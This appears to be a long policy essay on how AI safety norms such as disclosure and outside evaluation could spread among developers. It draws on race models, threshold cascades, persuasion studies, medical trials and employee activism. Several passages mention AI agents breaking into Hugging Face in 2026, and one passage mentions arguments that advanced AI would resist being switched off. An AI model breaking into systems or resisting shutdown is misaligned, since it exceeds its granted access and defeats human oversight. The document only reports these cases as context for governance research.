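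The analysis is theoretical and assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The paper acknowledges that companies entering a market later often do better, in which case there is less reason to rush. It also treats cooperation as all-or-nothing, deliberate and visible to rivals. Visibility seems the most doubtful of these assumptions for AI. If rivals cannot distinguish a full report from a selective one, a company can gain more from symbolic adoption than from honest disclosure, because it earns the same trust while withholding whatever is embarrassing.

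### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how careful to be, rather than just whether to cooperate. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

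A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

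When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. On these assumptions, building trust between the two teams can remove the risk by itself, because they choose full safety if their enmity falls to 0.5.

The paper's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

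The dangerous information in this model is about capability, and the model doesn't cover companies revealing their safety work, so its result is not an argument against the transparency norm as a whole. System cards contain both kinds of information, and a developer that took the result seriously could describe its tests and safeguards in detail without revealing how far ahead its unreleased models are. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Their model also has a single finishing line, whereas AI companies have so far kept overtaking each other with new releases.

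A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models voluntary pledges. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and, in the paper's main examples, move 1.5 times as fast, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

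Whether developers take precautions depends on the probability of disaster. Two unsafe developers earn the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better if 1.5 times their chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1, which means a risk below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers take precautions without outside pressure. Between these figures, they would all do better if all were safe, but the unsafe strategy still spreads.

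Punishing every unsafe developer reduces risk-taking in the middle range, but it also deters risk-taking that is beneficial when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers offer to sign a safety pledge, which is binding only if both developers sign. The other signatory, or an outside institution, can slow down a developer who signs and then breaks the pledge, but developers who refuse to sign go unpunished.

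In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to sign the pledge, keep it, punish those who sign and cheat, and skip safety precautions when competing with a rival who refuses to sign. Refusing therefore brings no advantage over a developer who uses this strategy, so the pledge spreads without a penalty for refusing. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers continue to sign and cheat.

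The conclusion that pledges can replace general regulation depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but does not harm the public. Under that assumption, a 30% risk of disaster counts as a gamble worth taking. If the model included harm to outsiders, precautions would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk, and the freedom to stay out of the pledge would look more like a defect. It is also unclear how one AI company could lawfully slow down another. The paper suggests damaging a cheat's public reputation, which is a weaker sanction. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, acknowledges that these models also simplify development by treating it as either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between.

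### From two developers to ten

When there are more than two companies, a developer has to consider how many others will comply. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, where joining gets safer as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of innovations too.

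Imagine ten developers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 discloses without waiting for anyone. This is enough for the developer with a threshold of 1 to disclose, and those two are enough for the developer with a threshold of 2. The process continues until all ten disclose.

If the threshold of 1 rises to 2 and the rest stay the same, the first developer still discloses, but nobody follows because all the others are waiting for at least two companies. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of companies disclosing falls from ten to one. Two of the nine holdouts would disclose if just one more company did. Someone who saw only that nine companies were holding out might well conclude that the industry was hostile to disclosure, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warned against.

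The cascade depends on companies having different thresholds. If all ten had the two-thirds threshold from the game above, each would wait for six of the other nine and none would start. The spread of thresholds can also matter in larger groups. Granovetter found that for 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the final number taking part jumps from about six to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2.

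The best target for someone trying to spread a norm is the company whose threshold is just above the current number of adopters. In the stalled example, lowering one company's threshold from 2 to 1 would be enough to restart the cascade, and that would be easier than converting the most stubborn company. Unfortunately, thresholds are invisible, and companies can misstate them. A company can easily say that it would disclose if everyone else did, even if it wouldn't.

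A cascade can also run backwards. Suppose all ten developers in the original example disclose, and each stops if the number of others disclosing falls below its threshold. If the developer with a threshold of 0 withdraws, the one with a threshold of 9 sees only eight others disclosing and stops too. The one with a threshold of 8 then sees only seven, and so on until nobody discloses. This is a reason to worry about promises that depend on what competitors do, even if every company makes them sincerely.

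### Experiments on tipping points

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, the researchers' confederates joined and kept pushing an alternative. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, let everyone in a group interact with everyone else, and varied the proportion of confederates.

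Psych Safety's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a summary of the study, reports that a minority could overturn the old convention once it exceeded roughly a quarter of the group. Smaller minorities failed. The researchers expected the critical size to vary with the setting.

If it held for ten AI developers, three determined companies could convert the rest. This is probably too optimistic for most safety norms. Pollock, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, objects that participants won $0.10 each time they coordinated, whereas socially useful behaviour often costs more than the alternative. A participant who kept using the old word after everyone else had switched earned nothing, but a company that keeps its test results secret after its rivals have published theirs may profit.

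The finding should transfer better to norms where companies mainly want to match each other, such as a common format for system cards or a shared definition of a serious incident. Most developers would gain from using whatever the others use, so a few that adopted a sensible format early and stuck to it might well set the standard.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), Andreoni and colleagues ran a large laboratory experiment in which they gradually changed participants' preferences so that an established norm became worse for them. Each participant had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the cost of acting differently from the others. Harmful norms often survived because deviating was costly, even though the group would have been better off changing.

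This is closer to the position of a developer that would like to be more open. It would have to abandon a norm of secrecy, and if it moves first, it may get bad press that its silent rivals avoid. The experiment suggests that such a developer may stay quiet even when most of its rivals would also prefer openness. Protecting early movers, or arranging for several companies to move on the same day, would address this problem more directly than trying to make them want openness more.

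### A handful of unequal companies

There are few frontier developers, and making the threshold model more realistic does not make such a small group much easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave people a small chance of acting before enough others had acted to meet their threshold, or of failing to act afterwards. They drew groups at random from populations whose average threshold was a quarter of the group.

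In groups of 100 and 1,000, the random behaviour kept cascades going despite gaps between people's thresholds, and everyone eventually took part. In groups of ten, outcomes still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 when people followed their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko concluded that leaders of small groups need to make sure everyone shows up, especially those willing to go first. An AI safety norm with ten potential adopters may similarly succeed or fail because of one company's decision.

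Companies also differ in influence, which Granovetter accounted for by giving some people's behaviour more weight than others'. In the stalled example with ten developers, suppose the lone discloser is the market leader and the rest count it as two companies. The two developers with a threshold of 2 now join, and the other seven follow. If the lone discloser is instead a small company that counts as half, even the original cascade stops after one company.

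In AI, the weight given to each company's adoption of a norm probably differs from one observer to another. OpenAI may watch Anthropic closely and barely notice a smaller developer, while a company releasing open models may pay most attention to Meta and the Chinese developers. A simple count of how many companies have adopted a norm could therefore be misleading.

Companies also differ in what they gain from disclosure. A company that is behind may gain more from reading its rivals' disclosures than from publishing its own, whereas a leader with a reputation for safety may benefit from disclosing even when nobody else does. There may be no single penalty or level of trust that would persuade both to disclose. But a few large companies can negotiate, sign contracts and remember who cheated last time, which strangers in a laboratory experiment cannot.

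Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it, which looks like the start of a cascade with thresholds of 0 and 1. But both companies were also under pressure after the summer's security incidents, so OpenAI might have made a similar promise without Anthropic's example. OpenAI has since adopted the norm only partially, which also fits poorly with threshold models because they count a company as either having adopted a norm or not.

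## Persuading individual researchers

Researchers may adopt a safety norm because someone has changed the consequences of ignoring it, or because they have come to want to follow it. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, called these two routes extrinsic and intrinsic. Extrinsic measures are constraints, which require or forbid certain AI designs, and incentives, which encourage or discourage them. Governments and institutions impose these measures and generally have to check for compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to choose safe and beneficial designs. Baum thought earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much.

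One of his reasons is that people react to rules. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But a ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags to protest censorship. The flag example is a common belief, not a measured result, but it's easy to imagine an equivalent in AI, where researchers who resent a rule about discussing risks comply with a paragraph of boilerplate.

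Baum also described ways to influence researchers' motivation directly. Advocates can cultivate norms within AI communities, so that members think they ought to pursue beneficial AI. They can send the message through people whom researchers respect, make beneficial AI sound appealing, and stigmatise AI that is not beneficial. Stigma doesn't fit well among these methods, because a researcher who drops a project for fear of colleagues' disapproval is responding to a sanction. It also seems the most likely to backfire with sceptics, who may feel accused.

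In 2017 there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so Baum took his examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. Since then, a few people have tested messages on AI researchers.

### Gates's interviews and reading list

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates emailed strangers, paid them to take part, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

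Gates argued to the researchers that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both arguments. Some expected developers to solve these problems in their normal work, or thought that testing would catch them before release. Many assumed that somebody else, such as the government or the leading companies, was taking care of the problems.

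When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation, but the researchers were reporting to their interviewer, and there was no comparison group. Their beliefs could also have shifted in either direction. During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated, which inflates that share.

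The interviews are more useful for learning what researchers wanted. Gates asked some of the researchers about working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would need to learn more first, or need a specific research question or an incentive. Some of those who weren't interested wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems.

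For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then had about 28 randomly selected conference authors rate eight short introductions to AI safety. Participants scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

*More is Different for AI*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first on all three measures. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last overall, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last. Both were popular among people already worried about AI risk, including Gates and Burns. In their comments, the researchers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and any emphasis on fear or extinction.

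The exact ranking is not very reliable. A reader of the study calculated that the gap in liking between the top two items (5.7 against 5.4) could easily be due to chance. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them, which may have affected the ratings; the second-placed item was a talk by Gates. The contrast between technical and philosophical pieces is more believable than any single item's rank because the written comments support it.

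A more serious problem is that Gates and Burns measured approval. Another reader pointed out that the best-liked pieces were also less direct about existential risk, so people might have preferred them for challenging their beliefs less. A third objected to the premise that the arguments were right and only needed better presentation. Many of the researchers seemed to know the basic case already and to reject it for reasons nobody had drawn out. This objection is a good one, because an advocate who assumes a sceptic has merely read the wrong essay will learn nothing from them and may miss a real flaw in the proposed norm.

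### Newer trials

Nobody seems to have repeated the ratings study with a larger group, but Field ran a similar study. He asked the experts in his survey the same questions about AI risk twice, and between the two rounds he gave each expert one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

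Experts rated Russell's piece the most convincing. Their views on risk moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did no better than the magazine article. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their minds. However, only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though it does make a large effect from five minutes' reading unlikely.

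A live event had a larger effect, though on a different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

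The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

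Two people changing their minds is no evidence that experts react badly to such talks, but there was a fairly clear trend across the whole audience for people's answers to change less the more they had already heard. The audience was also sympathetic, since people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The speaker was an author of the study, and the second survey came immediately after his talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report higher numbers, even anonymously.

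These results suggest that an advocate should spend more time on researchers who haven't considered the issue than on well-informed opponents. They provide little evidence about whether researchers would adopt the norms, because neither trial measured what participants did afterwards. A researcher could come to think extinction more likely and still refuse to share a result with a rival laboratory.

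### Changing doctors' habits

Medicine has much better evidence on behaviour, because researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of ways to get doctors to follow guidelines. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, has pooled the results for three of them:

- Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019) covers colleagues whom others see as likeable, trustworthy and influential, and who teach the recommended practice informally or in small groups. Most of the trials found them by asking professionals about their own networks.
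- Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) covers trained visitors who come to clinicians' workplaces to explain what to change.
- Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers programmes that measure professionals' performance against a standard and show them the result.

| Method | Trials reviewed | Median improvement in following recommended practice | Middle half of the results |
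|---|---|---|---|
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | 10.8 percentage points | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Educational visits | 69 | 5.6 percentage points | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 percentage points | 0.0 to 8.6 |

An improvement of 10.8 points means that professionals followed the recommended practice on about 11 more of every 100 occasions that called for it. The methods may not rank in the order the table shows, because the trials covered different practices and many combined several methods. Weighting the audit-and-feedback trials by size, for example, gives an average gain of 6.2 points. Still, all three methods usually help, though only modestly.

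In the audit trials, feedback worked better when it covered the individual's record rather than the team's, came through a respected local colleague, and included a specific plan for improvement. Comparing people with top performers helped, but comparing them with the average did not clearly help. Repeating the feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers.

Personal trust may matter more than public standing. In an online experiment on messages about AI's energy use, Brodeur found that the framing changed people's support for regulation and subsidies, but whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made hardly any difference. Those messengers were strangers to the audience, whereas an opinion leader in a hospital is someone colleagues already know and consult. A colleague the researcher knows may therefore be more persuasive than a famous name on an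 open letter, although nobody has compared the two in AI.

The medical results probably overstate what the same methods would achieve with AI sceptics. Doctors generally want their patients to recover, so a visitor only has to convince them that a particular treatment helps, whereas a sceptical AI researcher may reject the aim itself. The guidelines also specified exactly what doctors should do, and someone could check whether they did it. AI norms would have to be similarly specific to be audited, such as "state in each paper which misuse tests you ran" rather than "be transparent about risks".

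### The surgical checklist

Counting can mislead too. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a study comparing results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a surgical safety checklist. Operating teams used it to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the planned operation. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

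Ontario then made the surgical safety checklist mandatory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, and found no significant improvement in deaths, complications, readmissions or length of stay. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The surgeon Lucian Leape suggested in an accompanying editorial that many teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and he doubted their near-perfect figures (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). If he was right, much of Ontario's adoption was symbolic. Others think the gains in 2009 came less from the checklist than from an accompanying change in culture, as team members began to speak up. A province would find that change much harder to mandate than a checklist,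 because it requires, for example, that a junior nurse feel able to interrupt a surgeon.

The results may also differ for more mundane reasons. Urbach and colleagues looked at only the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, which may have been too short for habits to change. The complication rate in their study was much lower to begin with, perhaps partly because they relied on administrative records, so there was less room to see an improvement. And the 2009 study had no separate control group, so the improvement it reported may have had other causes.

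The case therefore doesn't prove that mandates fail, but it gives some support to Baum's claim that how people react to a rule they must carry out can determine whether it works. A laboratory could require a risk section in every paper and get one even if no author had thought about risk.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Sometimes people already support a practice and only need to learn that others do too. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). By custom, Saudi husbands had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only about 63% of the other men in the room agreed.

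The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. There was no clear rise in the number who had such a job.

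The correction helped without any argument about whether women should work, because most of these men already approved and had underestimated how many others did.

AI researchers misjudge one another's views on some subjects. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for their own views and for a guess at what share of the field agreed. Respondents guessed that 47% thought larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought private companies had too much influence on research. The actual share was 74%, more than 15 percentage points above their guess.

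On the question closest to safety, about 58% agreed that understanding the benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents' guesses were close to that figure. So in 2022, at least, advocates had no hidden majority to reveal on this point. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

The survey took place before ChatGPT, reached only about 5% of the researchers it was meant for, and did not ask about disclosing risks or cooperating with rivals. Researchers could misjudge how much their colleagues support those norms even if they don't misjudge concern about AGI. A laboratory could check this in an afternoon by anonymously asking its staff whether they would support a particular disclosure rule and how many colleagues they think would. If support turned out to be lower than people assumed, publishing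 the result would hurt the norm, so whoever runs the survey should decide what to do in that case before seeing the answers.

### Can persuasion be the main strategy?

The strongest argument against relying on persuasion is that researchers often don't make the decision, and persuading them doesn't reduce what their company gains by withholding its test results. The measured effects of persuasion are also modest, even in medicine, where the audience mostly shares the aim. Newcomers are the easiest to persuade, whereas senior staff at a resistant organisation have usually heard the arguments many times.

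Talking to researchers one by one would be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Gates's 97 interviews, at 50 minutes each, took about 80 hours, and up to 15 people reported doing something new at work. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 active NLP authors. Talking to each of them for 50 minutes would take about 5,300 hours, or roughly three years' work for one person. However, many would decline to talk, and a new action at work may be as small as reading a paper.

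Defenders of persuasion can reply that other strategies depend on it. Researchers review papers, write the tests and sit on the committees that draft rules, and in practice they decide whether a paper's risk section has any substance. Some will also put pressure on their employers. Advocates don't have to persuade everybody, because a norm can spread once enough people have adopted it. Persuading a company's leaders that the risk is serious can also change the company's incentives.

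The reply is convincing for conduct that researchers control themselves, such as discussing the risks of their own work or being candid with a colleague at another laboratory. It is much less convincing for decisions about releasing a model or admitting outside evaluators, where someone who isn't persuaded can overrule someone who is. Persuasion therefore seems a sensible first step with individuals but a poor main strategy for companies.

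### A conversation with one sceptic

Suppose Lena, a machine-learning researcher, works on making AI agents more capable. She thinks talk of catastrophe is hype, and her papers never discuss how her methods could fail or be misused. Her colleague Tom would like her to include a short section on this in her next paper. The evidence suggests an approach like the following, although nobody has tested the whole sequence.

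1. **Find the right person to ask.** Tom considers whom Lena goes to for technical advice. If it's someone else in the group who agrees with him, that person should have the conversation, because local opinion leaders had the largest median effect in the medical reviews. Suppose that it's Tom.

2. **Ask for one thing that she controls.** Tom asks for three or four sentences on the failures she tested for and what she found. He doesn't ask her to believe in extinction. As Field's survey showed, people who think the risks overstated may still want researchers to take them seriously.

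3. **Get her actual objection.** Gates's interviewees rejected the same argument for quite different reasons, so Tom asks Lena for hers before offering any of his own. She says that the company's safety team will catch any problems. He can answer that directly, by telling her what the team tests and what it leaves to authors. If the team really does cover everything, she has a point, and he should ask for less.

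4. **Use a recent technical example.** Tom describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and asks which parts of her method might make similar behaviour more or less likely. If she wants to read more, he sends one short piece by a machine-learning researcher. The participants in Gates and Burns' study wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophy and appeals to fear.

5. **Check before citing colleagues.** Lena says that nobody else in the group would bother with such a section. Tom doesn't know whether that's true, so he proposes an anonymous two-question poll. If most of the group would welcome the sections, the result may help her as it helped the men in Riyadh. If not, he drops this argument.

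6. **Work from her own papers.** Tom takes her last paper and one from the group with an excellent risk section, and they draft the missing sentences together. This follows the audit trials, in which feedback did more when it compared individuals with top performers and came with a specific plan.

7. **Look at the result once.** When the next paper is ready, Tom reads the section to see whether it reports a test or only says that all technology carries risks. Ontario's experience is a warning against counting a ticked box as success. If the section is empty, he asks her why, since she may have found the exercise useless for a good reason. He doesn't raise it at every meeting, because repeated feedback did less in the medical trials and she has already heard his case.

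## Pressure from a company's own employees

Employees who want their company to be more open can leave, refuse certain work, organise a petition or speak out publicly. A researcher who leaves takes valuable knowledge with them, possibly to a rival. A team that refuses a task delays it. A petition shows managers how many people might leave or refuse, and may put off recruits. A public statement can attract journalists and regulators.

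In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is partly because many staff want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear losing people they need. But he also credits journalists and outside advocates, and it is hard to tell how much employees contributed.

### When a threat to leave works

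Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting outside evaluators would cost a company $20 million, and that 20 researchers threaten to leave if it refuses. Each would cost $5 million to replace. If managers think each researcher has a 10% chance of leaving, they expect refusal to cost $10 million, so they refuse. If they think the chance is 30%, they expect refusal to cost $30 million, so they admit the evaluators. But the same researchers could not force a pause that costs $1 billion, because losing all 20 would cost only $100 million.

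Pressure should therefore work best when the staff have scarce skills, many of them agree, and the concession is easy for the company to make. Safe channels for raising concerns also help, because people can find out who agrees with them without risking their jobs. Pressure will probably fail when people would lose a lot of equity by leaving, or when the company can easily replace them. If AI companies automate much of their research, their researchers will lose some bargaining power.

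A safety researcher who resigns in protest may attract brief press coverage, but the company then has one fewer employee to sign the next internal petition. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about a decline in quality may be the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain.

Employees can also use their power for purposes other than promoting safety norms. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, they were nearly unanimous, and they had a financial interest in keeping the company intact. Staff who want a slower release will rarely have all three advantages.

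### Google and Project Maven

Google had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to develop AI that identified objects in drone footage. After the press revealed Google's role in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

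The protest changed what Google did, although the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

In early 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Both companies nonetheless agreed to supply AI for classified military work, according to BBC reporting relayed by Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. Google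 says its Pentagon agreement states that its systems should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or to select targets without proper human control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind over military uses, doubts that the company can control what happens inside secret systems.

Google probably had less to fear from its staff by then. It had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Military work had also become more valuable, and rivals were willing to do it. Employees who win a pledge should try to get it into a contract or a governance rule, because a company can delete a principle from its website without consulting them.

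### Non-disparagement terms

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former staff that it would not enforce the clause.

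This was a real change in practice, and it fits the pattern of concessions that are easy to make. OpenAI lost little by dropping the clause, whereas keeping it would have worried every employee with equity. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, credit media coverage for the change, but the media would have had much less to cover if Kokotajlo had signed.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

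- stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns, but it has not publicly accepted the letter's last request, which would have given it less control over its secrets.

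Other companies still restrict criticism. The Washington Post saw a Google DeepMind contract in Britain with a non-disparagement clause, and two current employees told the newspaper that such terms discourage staff from discussing AI's possible harms. Glavcom reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left in October 2026 over military work, has criticised Google, although she told the BBC that she was in principle barred from doing so for life.

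Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said in 2026 that this and "other suppression of dissent" undermined the company's whistleblowing policy. In the best-known case, Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had written a critical memoir, and in March 2025 the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Meta called the book false and out of date. The dispute was mostly unrelated to AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude that the company might enforce similar terms against them.

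### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

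Many signatories were senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Their views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

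Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

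Neither endorsement committed a company to do anything by a particular date. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed this to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei and Altman publicly supported slowing down, but by then their companies had disclosed more incidents and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a widely read warning. The letter may have made their pledges easier, but there is no way to tell by how much.

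The number of signatures is also a poor guide to how much pressure the letter created. Signing was fairly safe for employees whose chief executive or chief scientist had also signed, and the request was addressed to the government. The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn* took a bigger risk and asked more of their employers.

*Pacing the Frontier* probably helped most by giving companies that had underestimated their rivals' interest in cooperating some evidence of that interest. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A more demanding letter could use the same method by asking each company to accept a specific rule, such as letting outside evaluators speak freely to staff, once a stated number of rivals had accepted it.

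### What insiders reveal and what it costs them

Employees are a major source of information about corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7%.

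In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly because they had revealed the fraud. Money seems to encourage people to come forward. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

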